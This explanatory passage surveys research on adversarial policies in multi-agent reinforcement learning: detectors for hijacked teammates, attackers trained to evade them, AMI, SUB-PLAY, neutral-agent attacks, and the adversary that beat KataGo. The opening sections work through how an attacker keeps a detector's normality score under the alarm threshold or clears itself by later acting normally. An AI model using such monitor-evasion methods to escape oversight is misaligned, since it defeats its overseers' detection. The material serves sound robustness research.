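Liu and colleagues did not test their attack against a detector. The most relevant tests come from cooperative games, where an attacker takes over one member of a team and the other members try to notice. In *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), by Kazari, Shereen and Dán, each agent trains a network to predict its teammates' actions from what it can observe. It then gives every action a *normality score*,

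$$z_t=\log\frac{p_t(a_t)}{\max_a p_t(a)},$$

where $p_t(a)$ is the predicted probability of action $a$. The most likely action scores 0. If the predictions are 60%, 30% and 10%, the second action scores −0.69 and the third −1.79. The agent raises an alarm when the average score falls below a threshold.

A smaller attack budget would keep this average closer to its normal value. Suppose that normal actions average −0.5, the attacker's actions average −4, and the threshold is −1. A budget of 0.3 gives an average of $0.7\times(-0.5)+0.3\times(-4)=-1.55$, which triggers the alarm. A budget of 0.05 gives −0.68, which does not trigger it, although random variation would still do so in some games.

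Kazari and colleagues measured the detector's accuracy with the *AUC*, the chance that the detector rates an attacked episode as more suspicious than a normal one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Against an attacker trained only to lower the team's reward, the detector scored between 0.979 and 1 in four environments (two StarCraft scenarios, a chasing game and a foraging game). In one StarCraft scenario, with episodes of up to 150 steps, it detected the attack in fewer than ten steps on average, with almost no false alarms.

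They then trained attackers that knew the detector and received an extra reward for keeping the normality score high. In most of the games, attackers that were harder to detect did less damage. In foraging, however, an attacker did as much damage as one that ignored the detector, and the team noticed it only about 20% of the time. Kazari and colleagues suggest that teammates may see too little of each other's surroundings to make good predictions, or that the task may depend on such precise cooperation that a small deviation ruins it.

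Averaging over a whole episode can also hide an attacker that later behaves normally. In a simulation of robots spreading out over an area, *Discovering Antagonists in Networks of Systems* (2025) describes a hostile robot that the detector correctly flagged at first. The robot then made enough normal movements to raise its average above the threshold, and the detector cleared it.

Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2025), in *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use a running total that largely avoids this problem. Their detector works with continuous actions, such as motor commands, and predicts a bell-shaped distribution for each teammate. The score $z_t$ is now minus half the squared distance between the actual and predicted actions, measured relative to the predicted spread. If the predictions are right, an action with $d$ components has an average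 score of $m=-d/2$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma=\sqrt{d/2}$. The running total is

$$c_t=\max\Big(0,\ c_{t-1}+\frac{m-z_t}{\sigma}-w\Big),$$

where $w$ is a small allowance for normal variation. With four components and $w=0.5$, an action that scores −5 adds about 1.6 to the total. An average action subtracts 0.5, but the total can't fall below zero, so an attacker can't build up credit through good behaviour and spend it later. A second total works in the opposite direction and catches agents that are suspiciously predictable.

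The researchers tested this detector in four team games. Each cell in the table gives the team's average reward, followed by the detector's AUC.

| Attack on one team member | Multiwalker | Tag | World Comm | Pistonball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −12.7 | 101.8 | 37.6 | 228.6 |
| Trained only to do damage | −107.6 / 0.996 | 64.9 / 0.993 | 26.7 / 0.995 | 83.1 / 0.999 |
| Random actions | −75.6 / 0.995 | 68.1 / 0.843 | 30.4 / 0.677 | 202.1 / 0.997 |
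| Small change to each action | −42.7 / 0.674 | 90.4 / 0.653 | 34.7 / 0.884 | 215.1 / 0.581 |
| Trained to avoid the detector, version 1 | −96.9 / 0.929 | 65.1 / 0.988 | 27.8 / 0.992 | 95.5 / 0.907 |
| Trained to avoid the detector, version 2 | −89.6 / 0.954 | 69.2 / 0.968 | 30.1 / 0.912 | 139.3 / 0.876 |

The most damaging attacks were easy to detect in every game. Kazari and colleagues' figures don't fully support their broader conclusion that only attacks with very limited impact can partly escape detection. In World Comm, random actions lowered the team's reward by 19%, about two thirds of the damage done by the strongest attack, yet the detector's AUC was only 0.677. Version 2 of the detector-aware attack did about the same damage there but was much easier to detect. The attacks trained to avoid the detector were therefore not the stealthiest possible, and a better-trained attacker might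 do more damage without being noticed.

### From teammates to opponents

These detectors suit the hijacking scenario because the defender knows how the compromised agent normally behaves and can train a predictor on its past games. If the attacker built the opponent, there is no original policy to compare it with. The defender would have to decide what counts as normal across all honest opponents, including beginners and players with unusual styles, and the broader that range is, the harder it is to detect an adversary.

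A detector that watches for sudden changes in behaviour doesn't need such a standard. *Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs* (2024) uses running prediction errors to identify when an opponent switches strategy. This approach can flag honest players, who also change strategy, and it would miss an adversary that never switches because it lies down at the start of every game.

A defender who detects an adversary still needs a way to respond. In You Shall Not Pass, the runner could mask its view of the blocker, which protects it from the adversary but makes it weaker against a normal blocker. Suppose that a detector immediately recognised 95% of adversaries and wrongly flagged 5% of normal blockers, and that the runner masked its view only after an alarm. Based on the win rates in Gleave and colleagues' masking test, the adversary's win rate would fall from 86% to about 5%,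 while the normal blocker's would rise only from 47% to 49%. But if the runner and detector are both fixed, the attacker could train a new adversary against the combination.

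## Attackers among many agents

Kazari and colleagues tested their detectors in games where the victim was a team. An attacker can mislead several policies in a team, and the team's members react to one another as well as to the attacker. The attacker may control one of the team's own members, an opposing team that sees only part of the game, or a bystander that belongs to neither side.

### Several victims with one goal

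Suppose a team has $N$ victims, each with its own fixed policy $\pi_i$ and its own observation $o_i$. The reduction to a one-player problem still works if the formula multiplies the victims' separate action probabilities:

$$T_\alpha(s'\mid s,a_\alpha)=\sum_{a_1,\dots,a_N}\Big(\prod_{i=1}^N\pi_i(a_i\mid o_i)\Big)\,T(s'\mid s,a_\alpha,a_1,\dots,a_N).$$

The attacker has much more to learn, though. Ten soldiers with 15 possible actions each have about 577 billion possible combinations of actions, and the harm often depends on the combination rather than on any single action. Suppose four soldiers face four enemies, each enemy dies after four hits, and no soldier dies. If all the soldiers fire at the same enemy, one enemy dies in every round, and the enemies fire 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 shots before the last one dies. If each soldier picks a different enemy, the soldiers fire equally often, but all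 four enemies survive until the end of the fourth round and fire 16 shots.

A change in one victim's behaviour can also affect the others. If an attacker blocks the first soldier in a column, the second sees the first stop and waits, and the third meets the enemy alone. The Wolfpack attack exploits this. According to *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it first targets one agent and then selects others to attack, such as those whose policies change most. Wolfpack changes its victims' actions directly, while an adversary in a shared environment can only influence them through its own behaviour.

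Much of the evidence comes from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of small battles in StarCraft II. A team of soldiers fights an army run by the game's built-in program. Each soldier has its own agent, which sees only part of the battlefield, whereas in Guo and colleagues' two-player attack one agent ran a whole economy and army. Most teams train with algorithms such as MAPPO and QMIX, which use information about the whole battle during training but let each agent act on its own observations afterwards. QMIX also combines the agents' separate value estimates into one estimate for the team.

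### A compromised teammate

In *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) train one member of a cooperative team to make the others fail. They call the attack AMI, after "minority influence", a social psychology term for a small group changing the views of a majority. The attacker fully controls one agent (an attack budget of 1). It sees the complete game state during training, but the trained adversary acts only on its own past and present observations. The attacker doesn't know the victims' weights or rewards. It sets its own reward instead, which in StarCraft rises with the team's losses and falls with the enemy's losses.

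AMI adds a bonus for influencing the victims. Li and colleagues start from *mutual information*, which measures how much one event reveals about another. For the adversary's action $a_{\alpha,t}$ and victim $i$'s next action $a_{i,t+1}$, it is

$$H(a_{i,t+1})-H(a_{i,t+1}\mid a_{\alpha,t}),$$

where $H$ is entropy, and both terms take the state and the victims' current actions as known. The first term is the uncertainty about the victim's next action for someone who doesn't know what the adversary did. The second is the uncertainty that remains for someone who does. Li and colleagues keep only the first term, which they regard as a measure of influence in one direction, from the adversary to the victim.

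In this invented example, the adversary moves left or right with equal probability, and the victim then fires at enemy A or enemy B.

| Victim's next action | Mutual information | First term only |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0 | 0 |
| A if the adversary moved left, B if it moved right | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| A or B at random, whatever the adversary did | 0 | 0.69 |

The one-directional measure gives the maximum score to the last case, even though the adversary's choice made no difference there. It therefore measures how unpredictable the victim is rather than how much the adversary's latest action influenced it. This can still be useful over a whole game, because the adversary earns the bonus by bringing victims into situations where they act inconsistently.

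Li and colleagues argue that the second term can reward influence in the wrong direction, from the victims to the adversary. Because the victims' policies are fixed, the adversary could increase mutual information by making its own actions a good predictor of the victims' actions, without changing what the victims do. But the formula already conditions on the state and the victims' current actions, so the adversary's action can add information only if it affects what happens next, unless the agents remember something that the state leaves out. A simpler objection is that the second term rewards the adversary when victims respond predictably, and well-trained victims are probably most predictable when they are playing normally.

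The experiments support dropping the term. When Li and colleagues used mutual information as the bonus, the attack was often worse than the baseline with no bonus, and it got worse as they gave the bonus more weight.

### Target actions for the victims

Unpredictable victims don't necessarily fail, so Li and colleagues replace the goal of making them unpredictable with a target action for each one. The first entropy term is highest when the victim chooses uniformly among its actions. The final version of the bonus instead measures how close the victim's action probabilities come to a target. If $q_{i,t}$ is the predicted probability that victim $i$ will take its target action, then in games with a finite list of actions the bonus is

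$$I_t=-\sum_{i=1}^{N}2\,(1-q_{i,t}).$$

Raising the probability of a target action from 0.3 to 0.5 increases the bonus from −1.4 to −1.0. Li and colleagues write the formula as an $l_1$ distance, which reduces to this expression. They also tried four alternatives and found that the choice hardly mattered. This isn't surprising, because two of the alternatives, the probability itself and the $l_\infty$ distance, differ from the $l_1$ version only by a constant or a change of scale.

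A victim model supplies $q_{i,t}$. It learns from recorded games to predict each victim's next action from the state and every agent's current action. The attacker averages the model's predictions over all the actions the adversary might have taken, so the adversary's actual action affects the bonus for that step only through the choice of target. PPO has to learn from the bonuses at later steps which actions steer the victims.

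The targets come from a second reinforcement learning agent, the *targeted adversarial oracle*, which sees the whole state and aims to maximise the adversary's reward. One round of training has these steps:

1. The adversary plays a batch of games with the victims, while the oracle names a target action for every victim at every step.
2. The attacker updates the victim model.
3. PPO updates the oracle, using the adversary's reward without the bonus.
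4. The attacker calculates $r_{\alpha,t}+\lambda I_t$ for every step, where $\lambda$ is the weight of the bonus.
5. PPO updates the adversary on this combined reward.

As printed, step 3 seems to give the oracle nothing to learn from. The adversary's policy doesn't receive the targets as input, so a target can't affect the current batch of games. It can only change the bonus, which then changes the adversary's behaviour after the next update. The expected reward that follows is therefore the same for every target, and the right-hand side of the printed formula for the oracle's value doesn't depend on the current target. The code may work differently. For example, it could evaluate the victims' real actions, which would let the oracle learn which of them help the adversary.

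In practice, the oracle seems to choose sensible target actions. In a battle of ten marines against eleven, it selected moving north for some victims and east for others, and firing at different enemies for three of them. The victims behaved similarly. They split into two groups that reached the enemy at different times, and they spread their shots among many enemies. The compromised marine also walked up to the enemy and was killed.

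### Results for compromised teammates

Li and colleagues tested AMI in six SMAC battles and in six tasks from Multi-Agent MuJoCo, which divides one simulated robot among several agents. In HalfCheetah 6x1, for example, six agents each control one joint of a running robot, and the adversary tries to slow the robot down or make it run backwards. All the victims were trained with MAPPO, and the first agent on each team became the adversary.

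AMI did better than four other attacks in 10 of the 12 tasks, with five training runs each. Three of those attacks came from Gleave and colleagues, Wu and colleagues, and Guo and colleagues. The fourth was a method for altering several agents' observations, which Li and colleagues adapted to control actions instead. The paper presents these results as curves of the adversary's reward rather than win rates, which makes them hard to compare with results from other attacks.

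The researchers also tested the attack on ten e-puck2 robots, small wheeled robots whose task was to gather in one place. They trained the adversary in simulation, with the distance between the robots as its reward, then ran each attack ten times on the real robots. On average, AMI scored 5.43 more than the best alternative, and it outperformed every alternative at the 5% significance level. Li and colleagues describe this as the first real-world test of an adversarial policy.

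With the other attacks, the adversary drove away and the nine victims gathered as usual. With AMI, one victim left the group to join the adversary. A lone adversary is far from nine robots, so 9 of the 45 pairs are far apart. If one victim joins it, both are far from the other eight, which raises the number to 16. The victim's move is better evidence of influence than the score, because an adversary can raise the score just by driving away. But the other eight victims still completed their task.

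The best weight for the bonus was 0.1 in one StarCraft battle and 1 in HalfCheetah 6x1, and larger weights reduced performance. Li and colleagues suggest that a large bonus makes the value network unstable and increases the effect of errors in the victim model. Removing either the targets or the one-directional measure weakened the attack. In HalfCheetah, restoring the second entropy term made the attack weaker than the baseline.

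### An opponent that sees only part of the game

A compromised teammate in AMI can train with the full state of the game. In *SUB-PLAY*, Ma, Dai and colleagues (2024) consider an attacker who controls an opposing team and has incomplete observations even during training. The attacker knows how many victims there are but may not see all of them at once. Sensors may miss some victims at random, others may be too far away, and some may be in a region the attacker can't see into.

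The method divides the game into *subgames* according to how many victims an adversary can see. Against three victims there are four subgames, with zero, one, two or three visible, and each adversary has a separate policy for each subgame. During play, the adversary counts the visible victims and switches to the matching policy. The idea is that a policy for one subgame is easier to learn than a single policy for all of them.

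However, some subgames are rare. If an adversary sees each of three victims with probability 0.75, it sees none of them in only 1.6% of steps, so the policy for that case has little experience to learn from. The frequency of each subgame can also change during training. In one experiment with limited sight, the time an adversary spent seeing no victims rose from 3% to 14% as its policy changed.

Ma and colleagues deal with this by copying experience between subgames. Let $f_k$ be the share of steps with $k$ visible victims, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of these shares. A recorded step with $j$ visible victims is also added to the data for subgame $k$ with probability

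$$c_{j\to k}=\begin{cases}\min\big(1,\,(0.5-f_k+\sigma)^{|j-k|/\sqrt{N+1}}\big) & \text{if } f_k\le0.5,\\[4pt] \sigma^{|j-k|/\sqrt{N+1}} & \text{if } f_k>0.5.\end{cases}$$

Copying is more likely into rare subgames, and between subgames with similar numbers of visible victims. With three victims and a 0.75 chance of seeing each, the formula gives these probabilities:

| Victims seen | Share of steps | Copy to subgame 0 | Copy to subgame 1 | Copy to subgame 2 | Copy to subgame 3 |
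|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 100% | 73% | 26% | 13% |
| 1 | 14% | 81% | 100% | 51% | 26% |
| 2 | 42% | 66% | 73% | 100% | 51% |
| 3 | 42% | 54% | 54% | 51% | 100% |

The policy for zero visible victims now learns from about 64% of all steps instead of 1.6%, but only about one in forty of those steps was recorded when the adversary saw no victims. The copying therefore undoes much of the division between the four policies, which become variations on a general policy rather than specialists.

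The method also tests each new version of a policy and keeps the best one so far. Otherwise, training uses standard algorithms. Ma and colleagues used DDPG, in which agents learn separately, and MADDPG, in which they share information during training.

### Faster prey and slower predators

Ma and colleagues tested SUB-PLAY in two simple chasing games rather than in SMAC. In Predator-prey, the attacker controls the prey, and the victims are slower predators that try to collide with them. World Communication adds food, a forest that hides any agent inside it, and a lead predator that can see all the agents. The attacker controlled one to four prey against two or three predators.

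The researchers measured the *catch rate*, which is the share of games in which the predators caught the prey, and the average number of collisions per game. Each cell below gives both measures for two prey against three predators trained with MADDPG. Lower numbers mean a more successful attack.

| Prey policy | Each predator hidden with probability 0.25 | Sight limited to 0.5 units | World Communication |
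|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 92% / 14.3 | 94% / 14.3 | 70% / 4.5 |
| Baseline attack | 78% / 7.8 | 73% / 6.2 | 72% / 3.8 |
| Subgames only | 83% / 8.4 | 77% / 6.3 | 84% / 6.6 |
| Subgames and copying | 62% / 3.7 | 70% / 6.6 | 69% / 3.3 |
| Subgames and keeping the best version | 73% / 6.1 | 74% / 6.1 | 56% / 1.6 |
| Full method | 58% / 3.1 | 56% / 3.1 | 49% / 1.4 |

Dividing the game without copying any experience made the attack weaker than the baseline in all three settings. Much of the gain in World Communication comes from keeping the best version of each policy, which any attack could do. A separate test with limited sight suggests that the division still helps. The catch rate was 74% with one subgame, about the same as under the baseline attack, 64% with two and 59% with four. Training with two subgames took a little over half as long as with four.

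SUB-PLAY also usually outperformed two attacks that had more information: Guo and colleagues' reward-gap attack, which had direct access to the victims' rewards, and an attack trained against a series of earlier versions of the victims. SUB-PLAY had the lowest catch rate in 65 of 100 settings, compared with 22 for the attack that used earlier versions, 11 for the reward-gap attack and 2 for the baseline. Its training took about twice as long as the baseline's with MADDPG, but only about 2.4% as long as the victims' training.

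It is less clear that the prey exploit weaknesses in the predators' policies. They mostly run to the edge of the map at full speed and stay there, dodging predators that come near, which is a reasonable plan for any fast prey. The attack worked even when the prey couldn't see the predators. Their catch rate was 64%, compared with 63% when they could see everything, although they had more collisions. In most of these settings, the ordinary prey did no better than a simple program that moves in a fixed direction and changes course after a collision. The full method could therefore win largely by learning to flee properly.

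Against predators that followed simple hand-written rules, however, the adversarial prey were caught slightly more often than prey that also followed such rules (31% compared with 26% when each predator was hidden with probability 0.25). So the adversarial prey had learned behaviour that worked against the trained predators but not against every predator.

### A bystander on neither side

*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* trains bystanders to make the victims fail. These bystanders are agents on neither side, such as neutral units in StarCraft II or unrelated cars on the victim's road. Peng, Zheng and colleagues argue that this is more realistic than hijacking a teammate or joining the opposing side, because anyone can put another car on a public road.

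A bystander may not have access to the victims' rewards and may see only its surroundings. The researchers first describe a reward based on *failure paths*, the ways a victim's task can go wrong. They use two, damage to the victims and delay to their task, and add them with weights chosen by hand for each task. But measuring damage and delay at every step requires the full state of the game.

The main version of the attack needs only the adversaries' observations and the final result. At the end of an episode, the result $R_{\text{end}}$ is 0 if the victims completed their task and a large positive number if they did not. An LSTM network $M$ reads the adversaries' observations $o_t$ and estimates a reward for each step. The attacker trains it to minimise

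$$\Big(R_{\text{end}}-\sum_{t=1}^{l}M(o_t)\Big)^2,$$

where $l$ is the length of the episode. If a failure is worth 10 and the episode has three steps, estimates of 1, 3 and 6 fit perfectly. The adversaries then receive some reward before the end, which can help them learn which moves were useful.

But estimates of 0, 0 and 10 fit equally well, so the formula doesn't determine which steps deserve the credit. The network can find useful early signs only by comparing many episodes. If observations of a victim stuck behind a bystander usually come before a failure, the network can learn to give them a high reward. This version doesn't directly use damage or delay, because the network learns to match only the result. The attack therefore uses the same kind of information as the baseline's win-or-lose reward but spreads it over the episode.

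The adversaries train with QMIX so that several bystanders can learn to work together. The researchers tested them in four StarCraft battles and two driving tasks.

| Task | Victims | Success rate without an attack | Success rate under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1m | One marine against one marine | 100% | 4% |
| 1c_vs_30zg | One large walking machine against 30 small creatures | 100% | 10% |
| 8m | Eight marines against eight | 95% | 8% |
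| MMM | A mixed team of ten against an identical team | 96% | 0% |
| Highway | Three cars | 100% | 12% |
| Intersection | One car | 72% | 28% |

These are large effects for agents that take neither side, although the figures for the two driving tasks don't support the paper's claim that success fell to 10% or less everywhere. In most tasks, the estimated reward also worked much better than the reward from earlier attacks. With eight marines on each side, it lowered the victims' win rate by 80% on average, compared with 20% for the earlier reward. On the highway, the figures were 90% and 25%. In a difficult battle of six units against eight, both rewards lowered the win rate by 90%. Increasing the number of adversaries from one to three made the attack more effective.

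The researchers say that their neutral units do not directly harm the victims' army, but they do not explain in detail how the units cause the defeats. The units could distract the victims or simply stand in the way. The same problem is worse in the driving tasks. A collision and a late arrival both count as failures, so three adversarial cars could succeed by crashing into the victim or blocking its lane, even if the victim made no mistake.

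### Losing a teammate

The neutral-agent researchers also object to AMI because a team that loses a member may fail for lack of that member's help, even if the adversary misleads no one. They report that making one agent in a cooperative team act at random could "severely increase the failure rate", but give no figures. An adversarial teammate should therefore do clearly more damage than one that acts at random, stands still or is missing.

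Li and colleagues do not report any of these comparisons. In the battle of ten marines against eleven, the team fights nine against eleven once the adversary stops helping. In HalfCheetah, the attack takes over one of the running robot's six joints, and a robot with a faulty joint would probably run badly even if the other five controllers did nothing wrong. The rival attacks used the same compromised agent, so AMI's advantage over them can't come only from the loss of a teammate. But we can't tell from AMI's ranking among attacks how much of the total damage comes from influence over the victims.

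Kazari and colleagues' 2025 detector tests include both a trained attacker and a teammate that acts at random, which gives an idea of how much the objection matters. The table shows the average reward the team lost in each case.

| Game | Lost with a random teammate | Lost with a trained attacker | Random loss as a share of trained loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiwalker | 62.9 | 94.9 | 66% |
| Tag | 33.7 | 36.9 | 91% |
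| World Comm | 7.2 | 10.9 | 66% |
| Pistonball | 26.5 | 145.5 | 18% |

In three of the four games, a teammate acting at random did most of the damage that a trained attacker did. In Tag, training the attacker added almost nothing. In Pistonball, the exception, a trained attacker might succeed by physically blocking the ball, so even a large advantage over random play doesn't prove that the attacker misled the other agents. An agent that moves at random can also get in its teammates' way, so random play isn't equivalent to removing the agent.

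*CuDA2* avoids the problem by adding attackers to a complete team. Six marines learn to beat six enemies in nearly every battle, and then one, two or three "traitors" join their side. A second set of battles uses eight marines against eight. The traitors can't shoot at the original marines, but they can bump into them and disrupt their formation. The team still has all its original members, so it can't lose just because one of them stopped fighting.

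The traitors' basic reward is the negative of the victims' reward. The attack adds a bonus from the same kind of novelty detector as in Gong and colleagues' method, but the detector takes only the victims' positions as input. If $e(s)$ is the detector's prediction error in state $s$, the bonus for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is $\gamma e(s')-e(s)$. Apart from the effect of changes to the detector during training, these bonuses cancel over an episode except for a term that depends on the starting state. The bonus can therefore guide the traitors towards positions that are unusual for the victims without making exploration more rewarding than the attack.

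The researchers compared these traitors with others that stood still, acted at random or trained on the negative reward without the bonus. With one traitor against a team of six, the full method lowered the win rate most, whether the victims had trained with QMIX, MAPPO or VDN, a simpler relative of QMIX. With two or three traitors, it outperformed training without the bonus by a larger margin. The exact differences are hard to read because the paper shows these results as curves from five runs.

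Traitors trained without the bonus ran away, while those trained with it bumped into the victims at the start of the battle and then moved back and forth at the edge of their view. The comparison shows that a trained attacker can do more harm than an extra ally that is useless or erratic. It doesn't separate the effect of the collisions from the effect of what the victims see. An added traitor is also a different threat from a hijacked teammate.

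Li and colleagues could easily have made the missing comparison for a hijacked teammate by repeating their physical trials with the tenth robot switched off in a distant corner and counting how many of the other nine still gathered.

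## Planning against a known victim in board games

Most of the adversaries described so far react directly to what they observe. In a board game, an adversary can also plan. The rules are public and easy to simulate, so an attacker with a copy of the victim can test a move by running the victim's network on the resulting position to see how it would probably reply. Two research groups built attacks this way. They still trained a neural network, but replaced PPO with the method behind AlphaZero, a program that plays Go and chess.

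### Searching through future moves

*Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS) builds a tree of possible future positions, starting from the current one. On each pass, the program follows moves down the tree until it reaches a new position, which it adds. A neural network gives this position a *value*, which estimates who will win, and a *policy*, which assigns a probability to each next move. After many passes, the program usually plays the move it explored most. The number of passes before each move, or *visits*, measures how much the program searches.

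At a position $x$ where the searching player moves, the program follows the move to the next position $c$ that maximises

$$\bar V(c)+k\,\hat\pi(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(x)-1}}{1+N(c)}.$$

Here $\bar V(c)$ is the average value of the positions explored from $c$ onwards, $\hat\pi(c)$ is the move's probability under the policy, $N$ counts the positions in that part of the tree, and $k$ is a constant. Suppose $k=1$ and the program has explored 90 positions after move A and 10 after move B. The average values are 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B, and the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3. The scores are $0.6+0.7\times10/91\approx0.68$ for A and $0.5+0.3\times10/11\approx0.77$ for B. The program therefore explores B next, although A has the higher average value.

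The search also supplies the training signal. AlphaZero's network learns to predict which moves the search explored most and who won the game. Search usually finds better moves than the network alone, so each round of training improves the starting point for the next search.

On the opponent's turns, ordinary MCTS looks for the reply that is worst for the searching player. This is sensible against a strong, unknown opponent, but it undervalues traps. Suppose a trap loses to one correct reply and wins against every other, and the victim finds the correct reply 10% of the time. Ordinary search eventually rates the trap as a loss and chooses a solid move that wins 60% of games. If the search instead samples replies from the victim's policy, it estimates a 90% win rate for the trap.

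*BRExIt* (2022) describes a compromise in which the opponent's policy only guides the search at the opponent's turns. The search first favours a best response to the real opponent, but with enough visits it converges on the best response to a perfectly rational one. An attacker wants the search to account for the victim's mistakes throughout, so both attacks always draw the victim's replies from a model. This carries a risk, which *Know your Enemy* (2023) points out for search with a deterministic opponent model. If the model differs from the real opponent, the search can't converge to the optimal strategy.

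### Learned best responses as a measure of exploitability

In *Approximate Exploitability* (2022), Timbers, Bard and colleagues use this kind of search to estimate how badly a fixed agent can lose. Their algorithm, ISMCTS-BR, also handles games with hidden information, such as poker. Before each move, it repeats these steps:

1. Calculate how likely the victim is to hold each possible hand, given its policy and its actions so far.
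2. Draw one of these hands.
3. Move down the tree, choosing the adversary's moves with a formula like the one above and drawing the victim's moves from its policy.
4. Estimate the value of the new position with the adversary's network, and update the tree.

Suppose the victim is equally likely to hold a strong or a weak hand, and raises with 90% of strong hands and 30% of weak ones. After a raise, the chance of a strong hand is $0.45/(0.45+0.15)=75\%$. Go has no hidden information, so the first two steps are unnecessary.

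Timbers and colleagues first tested the algorithm on opponents that are easy to beat. It achieved at least 95% of the best possible result against players that moved at random in 11 of 12 games, including versions of poker, the pursuit game Scotland Yard, Connect 4 and Go. For the largest games, they assumed a perfect player would always win. The algorithm also achieved 95% or more, after rounding, against rough approximations of a Nash equilibrium in seven small games.

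### Why the score is only a lower bound

Let $u_\alpha(\pi_\alpha,\pi_\nu)$ be the adversary's expected result when it plays policy $\pi_\alpha$ against the victim's fixed policy $\pi_\nu$. For any trained adversary $\hat\pi_\alpha$,

$$u_\alpha(\hat\pi_\alpha,\pi_\nu)\ \le\ \max_{\pi_\alpha}u_\alpha(\pi_\alpha,\pi_\nu).$$

The right-hand side is the result of an exact best response. Exploitability is the difference between this result and the result under perfect play by both sides, so a weaker adversary can only underestimate exploitability. The inequality holds even if the adversary has a poor model of the victim, as long as the attacker measures the adversary's results in real games.

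In two-player limit Texas hold'em, Timbers and colleagues could compare their estimates with exact values. The table shows winnings in big blinds per hand, summed over both seats. *Local best response* is an older method that combines a shallow search with a simple rule for valuing poker hands.

| Victim | Local best response | ISMCTS-BR | Exact best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
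| Always calls | 2.31 | 2.27 | 2.33 |
| Plays at random | 5.69 | 7.96 | 8.80 |

The gap can be much larger for a strong victim. Against a reconstruction of Slumbot, a no-limit poker program, ISMCTS-BR won 1.26 big blinds per hand. In earlier tests against the original Slumbot, local best response won 0.52 or 0.76, depending on the bets it could make. When researchers forced local best response to check or call through the first two rounds of betting, it won about 4. If the reconstruction was accurate, ISMCTS-BR won less than a third of what an attacker could.

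In Go, the bound depended heavily on how the adversary was trained. Timbers and colleagues tested two AlphaZero agents whose value networks learned differently. The weaker agent won only 23% of games against the stronger one, but the adversary beat the weaker agent in about 20% of games and the stronger one in 40%. They conclude that the weaker agent was less exploitable. They then trained the adversary in stages, first against a victim that searched one position per move and finally against one that searched 800, and its win rate rose to around 90%. Because better training raised the win rate so far above both earlier figures, the difference between 20% and 40% is weak evidence about which agent is more exploitable.

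Exploitability also does not measure how hard a weakness is to find. In Leduc poker, a player that always folds and a rough equilibrium strategy have almost the same exploitability (1.00 and 1.01), but ISMCTS-BR needed more training to exploit the equilibrium strategy.

### Training against a frozen KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns by self-play with an AlphaZero-style algorithm. To train their adversary, Wang and colleagues replaced self-play with *victim-play*, in which the adversary plays a frozen copy of KataGo and trains only on positions from its own turns. Training also on the victim's turns would teach the adversary to imitate KataGo.

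The adversary started from random weights, partly so that it would look for weaknesses instead of becoming another strong Go player. Its network was much smaller than the victim's and needed about 1/48 as much computation per position. A random network loses almost every game against KataGo, so the attack had the same shortage of wins as PPO. KataGo's training method reduces this problem because the network learns to predict more than the winner, such as which player will own each point on the board, so the adversary can learn something about Go even from games it loses.

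### Modelling the victim inside the search

Wang and colleagues call their search *adversarial MCTS*, or A-MCTS. They describe four ways to predict the victim's moves:

| Variant | Prediction of the victim's move | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A-MCTS-S | A draw from the victim's policy network | One network evaluation |
| A-MCTS-S++ | The same, averaged over rotations and reflections of the board | Up to eight evaluations |
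| A-MCTS-R | A complete search by the victim | As many evaluations as the victim's visits |
| A-MCTS-VM | A draw from a copy of the victim's network, retrained on its games against the adversary | One evaluation, plus the extra training |

The S variant closely matches a victim that plays without search, but it underestimates one that searches. The R variant corrects this but needs far more computation. If the adversary uses 600 visits and the victim 4,096, predicting the victim's replies could take about 2.5 million evaluations per move. The VM variant is a proposed way to avoid this computation, but Wang and colleagues report no results for it.

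The adversary was trained with the S variant, which was good enough for most purposes. Against the final adversary's victims, the S++ variant did no better, and neither did the R variant when the victim used up to 128 visits. The S variant's simple model of the victim caused some losses against a victim using a million visits. The adversary lost nine of 50 games, five of them after making a mistake in a winning position. Simulating only 100 victim visits would have corrected the mistake in three of those five positions, though one needed 100,000. An attacker could therefore benefit from simulating part of the victim's search without running all of it.

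### A sequence of stronger victims

KataGo's developers publish earlier versions of its network, which let Wang and colleagues start training their adversary against an easier opponent. They used a *curriculum*, a sequence of increasingly strong opponents, and moved to the next version when the adversary won more than half its games. After reaching the newest network, they increased the victim's search, mostly by doubling it, and required a 75% win rate at each stage.

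The longer of the two curricula had 28 stages, starting with a small, early network that played without search and ending with the newest network at 131,072 visits. Such a curriculum keeps wins common enough for the adversary to learn from, without the exploration bonuses that other researchers added to PPO. But it requires access to earlier or weaker versions of the victim. Tactics can also stop working between stages. An adversary that beat the earliest network did poorly against later ones, and one trained against the newest did poorly against the earliest.

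### Winning by making the victim pass

The first adversary trained only against victims without search. It won 99.9% of games against the newest network after the equivalent of 20.4 days of training on one V100 graphics processor (GPU). This was 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

The adversary won by making KataGo pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the rules used in these games then score the board as it stands. The adversary secured one corner and scattered stones through the much larger area that KataGo controlled. KataGo passed, the adversary passed too, and the scattered stones prevented KataGo from scoring that area. After KataGo's last move, its network estimated KataGo's chance of winning at over 99.5%.

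The win looks like a technicality because human players would usually agree that the scattered stones were dead and remove them. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo trained under these rules and that they had switched off its options for human-style scoring. The weakness is real and isn't hard to exploit. A simple program that played random moves near the edge won 45% of its games against KataGo's network playing black without search.

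The attack also depended on the victim's lack of search. With the S variant, the adversary's win rate fell to 15% when the victim used eight visits. With the R variant, it won 88% of games at eight visits but only 8% at 16. Wang and colleagues then blocked the trick by forbidding the victim to pass while passing could still affect the result. The adversary lost every game against this modified victim, so they repeated the attack.

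### The cyclic attack

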